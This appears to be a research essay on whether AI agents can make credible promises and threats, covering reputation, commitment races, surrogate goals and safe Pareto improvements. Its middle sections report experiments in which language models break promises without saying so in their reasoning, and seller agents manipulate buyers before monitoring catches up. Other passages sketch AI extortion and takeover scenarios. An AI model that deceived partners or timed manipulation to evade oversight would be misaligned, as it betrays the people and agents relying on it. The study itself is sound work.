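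Economists disagree somewhat about how much a hidden contract can achieve. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that such a contract commits nobody if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between owner and manager and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, a hidden contract can still serve as a commitment. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that if both sides can sign contracts in a game played in turns, hidden delegation can support outcomes that are better for both. But such games have several stable outcomes, so the players may not reach the better ones.

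Drawing on a 2019 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer about delegates with modified goals, Leskelä objects that the owner must already be able to commit the delegate credibly to its new incentives. If an AI system sends a copy of itself with a different goal, the copy's goal is as hard to verify as the original's. Some goals may be easier to verify than others, because an agent that has them will behave in recognisable ways. But an agent with a different goal could imitate that behaviour for as long as it was useful.

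A partial remedy is to train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. If two AI systems are dividing a territory, for example, one could train a delegate to reject any offer below 60%, and the other could inspect the training data and rewards. Such a delegate is probably easier to understand than a generally intelligent system, although the observer still can't be sure what the delegate has learned. The larger difficulty, as Leskelä notes, comes after the negotiation, because carrying out the result will probably require a more capable agent. If the delegate rejects an offer of 50%, the system that trained it still has to fight for the territory or do without it, and may prefer to reopen the talks.

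A delegate can negotiate almost any contract, but whether delegation works for a given AI design depends mostly on whether others can verify the delegate's incentives. Creating a new delegate for every negotiation would take resources, so delegation seems to suit a few large bargains better than everyday trade.

### Reputation and rising stakes

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their word even without a device or a delegate. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled agents who cannot know one another's motives and have to judge by actions. These agents benefit from building a reputation through reliable behaviour, but at some point they can also benefit from exploiting it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) compares reputation to collateral, because an agent that cheats loses something valuable. An agent can stake its reputation on any promise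 whose breach others would notice, and partners can check its record without understanding its design.

Leskelä doubts that reputation will keep agents to their commitments when the stakes rise over time. Suppose an agent expects three deals, with stakes of 1, 10 and 100. Keeping its word earns it the stake, while betraying its partner earns double and ends all further dealings. The agent earns the most by keeping its word in the first two deals and betraying its partner in the third, where the stake is largest.

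| When the agent betrays | Deal worth 1 | Deal worth 10 | Deal worth 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 10 | 100 | 111 |
| First deal | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Second deal | 1 | 20 | – | 21 |
| Third deal | 1 | 10 | 200 | 211 |

The most profitable plan is to be honest in the first two deals and then betray. Until it betrays, an agent with this plan behaves exactly like an honest one, so its good record is weak evidence that it will stay honest.

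Rising stakes alone do not cause the problem, because the prospect of a larger deal gives agents a reason to stay honest in the current one. With even a 5% chance of a fourth deal worth 1,000, an agent would gain as much on average by waiting to betray in that deal as by betraying in the third. The argument therefore also depends on Leskelä's point that agents competing for expansion expect fewer later dealings as the stakes rise, because one of them may be able to wipe out the others. An agent's reputation then loses its value just when betrayal is most tempting. A central power could punish betrayal even in the last deal, but the scenario would no longer be multipolar. Agents might also value keeping promises for its own sake, though others would need evidence of this, perhaps from how the agents came to have that value.

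A commenter on LessWrong replied that the problem partly corrects itself. If honesty in small matters is weak evidence, fewer agents will fake it, which makes it stronger evidence. We can test this with the three deals. Suppose half the agents are willing to betray, and a partner gains the stake from an honest agent but loses twice the stake to a betrayer. If every betrayer waits for the third deal, the partner would lose 50 on average in that deal, so it will refuse. Betrayers then do better to take their 20 in the second deal, which makes an agent that is honest in the first two deals more trustworthy.

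In equilibrium, half the betrayers still wait. Two thirds of the agents with clean records are then honest, and the partner breaks even on the third deal. For betrayers to be indifferent between waiting and betraying earlier, partners must accept only one in twenty of the large deals. So the commenter is right that the evidence becomes stronger, but most of the valuable deals still don't happen. The correction also depends on the betrayer giving something up by being honest early, in this case the extra 10 it could have taken in the second deal. If early betrayal earned nothing extra, betrayers would lose nothing by faking honesty, and a clean record would remain uninformative.

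The same commenter suggests, more usefully, that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a future of many small interactions. If they split the deal worth 100 into a hundred deals worth 1, a betrayer who waits for the last one earns 101, only 1 more than an honest agent. This could work well for trade that the parties can divide into instalments, but less well for a decision such as whether to launch a surprise attack.

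Recent experiments suggest that language models don't reliably keep promises to one another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models in six kinds of one-off game and let them choose their moves privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking them. Since the models hadn't chosen these promises, this is weak evidence of how they treat promises they choose themselves.

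Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Lie* (2026), therefore let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In a game where diners split the bill equally and can order cheap or expensive meals, it broke all of them in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round of the same game. Repetition may have made Claude more honest, but it isn't enough for every model. Broken announcements weren't always harmful. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

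The stakes in that experiment stayed the same, so it doesn't test Leskelä's argument directly. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) varied the sums in investment games and found that models were somewhat less willing to trust when they could lose more. This shows some caution in the investor, but not whether the partner would become less honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to the question of timing. It simulated a market where buyers had only reputation to rely on and nobody had instructed the sellers to cheat. Probes of the seller agents detected manipulation at a rate of 43.4%, aimed at the early rounds, before buyers' monitoring had caught up.

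Reputation may also work less well between agents of different kinds. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the cooperation that came from repeated play fell sharply when the models' partners kept changing. When Shi and colleagues had different models play ten-round games together, some treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted to the end. The LessWrong commenter had anticipated a more extreme case, in which some population of minds takes constant small lies as a sign of honesty in large matters.

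## Threats, promises and the race to commit first

Leskelä expects AI systems to find it much easier to make credible promises than credible threats. Most of the six ways of committing require some work from the other side, such as inspecting an agent, helping to pay for an arbitrator or watching a delegate's training. An agent that is offered a good trade has a reason to do that work, but the target of a threat has little reason to and can refuse.

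Human institutions show the same asymmetry. No respectable lawyer would draw up a contract obliging a kidnapper to kill the hostages if the ransom doesn't arrive, and no court would enforce one. The kidnapper could still privately resolve to kill them, but Leskelä considers this unwise. Leskelä also hopes the builders of an arbitrator would prevent agents from using it for extortion, since extortion makes the participants worse off on average.

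Simple automatic devices are an exception, since they suit threats and are easy for the target to verify. If these devices were the only reliable way to commit, threats would be easier to make credible than promises.

A threat may also need less credibility than a promise. In Clifton's example, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if it refuses and the threatener follows through, so giving in is better on average if the target thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. If the threatened loss is 1,000, a probability above 0.5% is enough. By contrast, a seller who would gain 2 from a sale and lose 10 if the buyer didn't pay has to be more than 83% sure that the buyer will pay. A severe enough threat could therefore work on evidence too weak to persuade anyone to trade, at least against a target that considers only what will happen if it gives in or refuses.

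### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) concerns agents of this kind, which Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. The term usually has a broader meaning, but here it means agents that ignore history completely. Even if someone has maliciously left them with only bad options, they pick the best one. This makes them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually keeps such behaviour in check, because a child who hands over lunch money can expect the bully to come back. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to work.

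Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent that could badly hurt another can extract concessions by committing to a threat, unless the target has already committed to refuse. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, which leads to a commitment race.

Being first in this sense depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own, not on the clock. Suppose A locks in a demand on Monday, and B locks in another on Friday without having heard about A's. A gains nothing from committing earlier, because B couldn't submit to a demand it didn't know about. An agent can also learn about a commitment without being told, by predicting or simulating the other agent. Kokotajlo sees this as a constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.

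Agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments can lock in a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One objects to demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other objects to demands for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give, which grants each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

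These rules can produce very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of territory, of which A can use all and B at most 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B uses Nash, A will demand 67 and B will demand 50. Each demand is fair by the rule of the system making it but bullying by the other's rule, so both systems have committed themselves to fight.

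Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not see this coming, because the motive to commit early could make them act before they had thought it through. Together they would gain by learning more first, but each gains individually by moving sooner. Humans rarely end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might be different. An AI could adopt a devastating commitment just by altering its code, others would find the commitment easier to believe, and some AI systems would be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo described these claims as weakly held and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, but by September 2020 considered it one of the most important things to think about.

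Leskelä's essay thanks Kokotajlo for conversations and feedback but never mentions commitment races. CLR also lists Kokotajlo's post among its research.

### How credibility affects the race

Kokotajlo expects credibility to come more easily to AI systems than to humans, and Leskelä doubts it, although neither author compares the two arguments. If Leskelä is right, AI systems should have less to gain by committing first.

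*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each learns of the other's lock-in only after a delay, so both may lock in before either finds out. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict leaves each system with 10.

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
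| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

Suppose first that each system always believes a lock-in that it sees. If q is the chance that B has locked in unseen, A averages 60 − 50q by locking in and 50 − 10q by waiting, so A does better by locking in when q is below 25%. As in Chicken, there is a stable outcome in which both systems act at random, each locking in one time in four. They then fight in one meeting out of 16 and average 47.5 each, compared with 50 if both always waited.

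Now suppose B never locks in, but believes A's lock-in only with probability v and fights if it doesn't. A averages 60v + 10(1 − v) by locking in, which is more than 50 only if v is above 0.8. Combining the two uncertainties gives these limits:

| Chance that the other system believes a lock-in it sees | Locking in pays if the chance of an unseen rival lock-in is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 95% | 21% |
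| 90% | 16% |
| 80% or less | never pays |

Poor credibility therefore weakens the motive to race and can remove it. But conflict becomes only slightly rarer at first. At 90% credibility, each system locks in about 16% of the time in the stable outcome, and the chance of conflict falls only from 6% to 5%, because some fights now start when one system doubts the other's lock-in. Systems that overestimated their own credibility would lock in more often. If two systems lock in without seeing each other do so, they end up in conflict even if neither would have believed the other.

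### Would capable agents race?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so nobody gains by making it, however early they commit. In the example with 100, B would accept a demand for 60 slightly less than 80% of the time. Refusing one time in five has the same effect on A as disbelieving A one time in five.

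Once A has locked in, this policy leaves B worse off, with an average of about 34 instead of the 40 it would get by giving in. The policy is worth having if it deters A beforehand, but a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would abandon it once deterrence had failed. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this way. Developers might follow standard theories of rational choice, which are consequentialist in the narrow sense, or a system might get caught in a race before it was wise enough to avoid one.

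Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what to do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. Another commenter pointed out that aggressive agents can be as stubborn as fair ones. A policy of sometimes refusing won't deter an agent that has committed to demanding 60 because it fears that any flexibility would weaken its position.

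Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic in the later discussion, suggesting, for example, that AI systems could put off thinking about what their rivals might do until they had found a good bargaining policy. Kokotajlo still considered the problem a top priority, but expected AI systems to cooperate better than humans do. Dai asked why AI systems would be any better at this if they learned from humans or deferred to them.

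*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents have no reason to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it needs, provided it commits before looking at the other side's commitment. The post also proposes a way to make clashes less destructive. If two agents each demand 51% of a pie, each destroys a small part of the other's share, and both end up with 47%. By the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each with 20%, so the scheme mostly protects against small misjudgements.

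Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by giving in to rivals that had committed without foreseeing that it would give in. If agents make this exception, a rival that commits stubbornly and without much thought can win again, and the race to commit first may return. The author still thought the proportional penalties might work.

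### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since worked on preventing incompatible commitments and limiting the damage they do. In a March 2021 overview for CLR, Clifton wrote that much of its recent thinking about multi-agent systems concerned incompatible commitments and incompatible beliefs. The overview refers to commitment races but not to Leskelä's essay.

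It also describes an experiment on agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how the other learns. Agents from separate training runs still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones, they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than others they could have reached. This is a concern if companies train their systems separately, because each system could learn a workable convention that clashes with the other's.

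One way to limit the damage is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who leaves some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. DiGiovanni would have the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, to give Alice a reason to choose the harmless threat.

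Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really has this goal, so surrogate goals face the same objection that Leskelä raised against delegates, whose modified goals are also hard to verify. Oesterheld and colleagues tested a more basic question, whether a language model can respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. Across 101 scenarios, fine-tuning the model or dividing the task into three steps worked much better than simply instructing it. In the three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. This prevents the model from refusing more often because it knows that the original threat is harmless. The method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The results show that a model can be made to behave this way, but not that a rival could verify that it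 does.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, so the method could help the two systems in Kokotajlo's example. One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two research agendas is now about safe Pareto improvements.

Renegotiation is another kind. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands an equal share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses, so their original programs lead to catastrophe. But each could add a clause that applies if the other's program has a matching clause and their demands still clash. Under it, both would try to take over without using doomsday devices. This would avoid the worst outcome without either system lowering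 its demand. The systems could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise research on how much such clauses could achieve. If agents are transparent enough to each other, they plausibly have individual reasons to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred trade. In the example with 100, each system would be guaranteed at least 40, the amount it gets by conceding to a demand for 60.

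However, making failure less harmful can encourage harder bargaining. Suppose a failed negotiation now leaves each system with 40 instead of 10. If both still lock in one time in four, their average rises from 47.5 to 49.4. But if q is the chance that the rival locks in, locking in now averages 60 − 20q and waiting averages 50 − 10q, so locking in is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will wait. Both then lock in and get 40 each, less than the 47.5 they averaged before.

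DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage others to demand more. One possible condition is that an agent's demand must not depend on whether the other side takes part. A system could satisfy this by demanding 60 in either case, even if it chose 60 only because it expected a milder conflict. A stricter condition would hold it to the demand it would have made if it had known the other side wouldn't take part. CLR hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

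The existing results also assume that agents can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in different circumstances, which requires much of the transparency that Leskelä doubts AI systems will have. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Opaque agents could find this easier, but they would still need a reason to keep their commitments.

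The April 2026 agenda also warns that early AI systems or their developers could rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse hasty, irreversible commitments, and has found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. But it also cautions that interventions against hasty commitments could backfire by delaying helpful ones.

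### Refusing to look

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) presents a broader model that sets aside Leskelä's main question. It assumes that agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information. DiGiovanni acknowledges that real agents will often fall short of this, but doesn't expect it to change much about the most promising interventions, such as safe Pareto improvements. That may be right, but credibility still affects how often agents would need those interventions. In the example with 100, it determines whether locking in is worthwhile at all.

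In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent can use the time before bargaining to commit itself, prepare further, or open and close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. A later edit adds that an agent's program may react to whether the other agent looked before committing. DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* why this could make agents prefer not to look. If agent B looks first, it is probably willing to adjust to what it finds, so agent A has a reason to demand more from B.

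Suppose A demands 60 from an opponent that looks and usually 50 from one that doesn't. B is sure to get 40 if it looks. If it commits to 50 without looking, it gets 50 if A has demanded 50 and 10 if A has demanded 60. Committing without looking is therefore better on average if the chance that A demands 60 is below 25%. B could instead commit to lowering its demand if the two demands clash, but A would then have a reason to demand more from a program with that clause. DiGiovanni notes the resemblance to commitment races but avoids relying on the term because it carries assumptions that the argument doesn't need.

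Leskelä argues that a target may protect itself from threats by refusing to look at the other side's commitments. But if both sides refuse, neither can notice that their demands clash. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether an agent can force another to verify the commitments it has made. If it can, refusing to look no longer protects the target, and Leskelä's main reason for expecting promises to be easier than threats no longer applies.
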